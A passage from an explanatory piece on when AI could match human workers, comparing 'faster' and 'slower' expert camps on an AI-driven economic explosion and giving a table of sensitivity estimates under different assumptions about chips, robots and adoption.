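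Some people who expect a transition within years think these limits will have little effect at first, because AI research needs no new factories. 80,000 Hours describes a "faster" camp, mostly people with backgrounds in mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, who expect AI to improve its own software dramatically within 3 to 12 months and then drive an industrial explosion. A "slower" camp, mostly economists, expects chips and robots to drive the acceleration over 5 to 20 years. The slower camp often has in mind the GATE model's default scenario, in which the economy doubles within five years of AI being able to do 10 per cent of tasks and is 30 times larger after fifteen years.

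Both camps assume that AI keeps improving until it can do most work. People who think an explosion is many decades away, or will never happen, usually reject that assumption or think that humans will still have to do a few essential tasks. Financial markets don't seem to be pricing in faster growth either, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges.

The table changes one assumption at a time in the calculation that starts with OpenAI's 7 million workers. The last two rows use the robot estimates instead. The date depends most on when human-level AI arrives and how fast robots multiply, and much less on how many workers each chip can support.

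| Assumption | Machines match human workers | Change in years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million AI workers, 2.6-fold growth a year | 2032 | – |
| AI research multiplies the number of workers 27-fold | 2028 | 3.4 earlier |
| All the world's AI chips count, not just OpenAI's | 2029 | 2.5 earlier |
| Capacity grows 4.6-fold a year | 2029 | 2.4 earlier |
| Each worker needs ten times as many tokens | 2034 | 2.4 later |
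| Computing power doubles only every 16 months after 2027 | 2035 | 3.6 later |
| Employers' use of AI labour grows 50 per cent a year | 2041 | 8.9 later |
| AI can't do every job until 2050 | 2050 | 18 later |
| Robots must match physical workers and double every year | 2039–2041 | 7 to 9 later |
| Robots must match physical workers and double every three years | 2056–2062 | 24 to 30 later |
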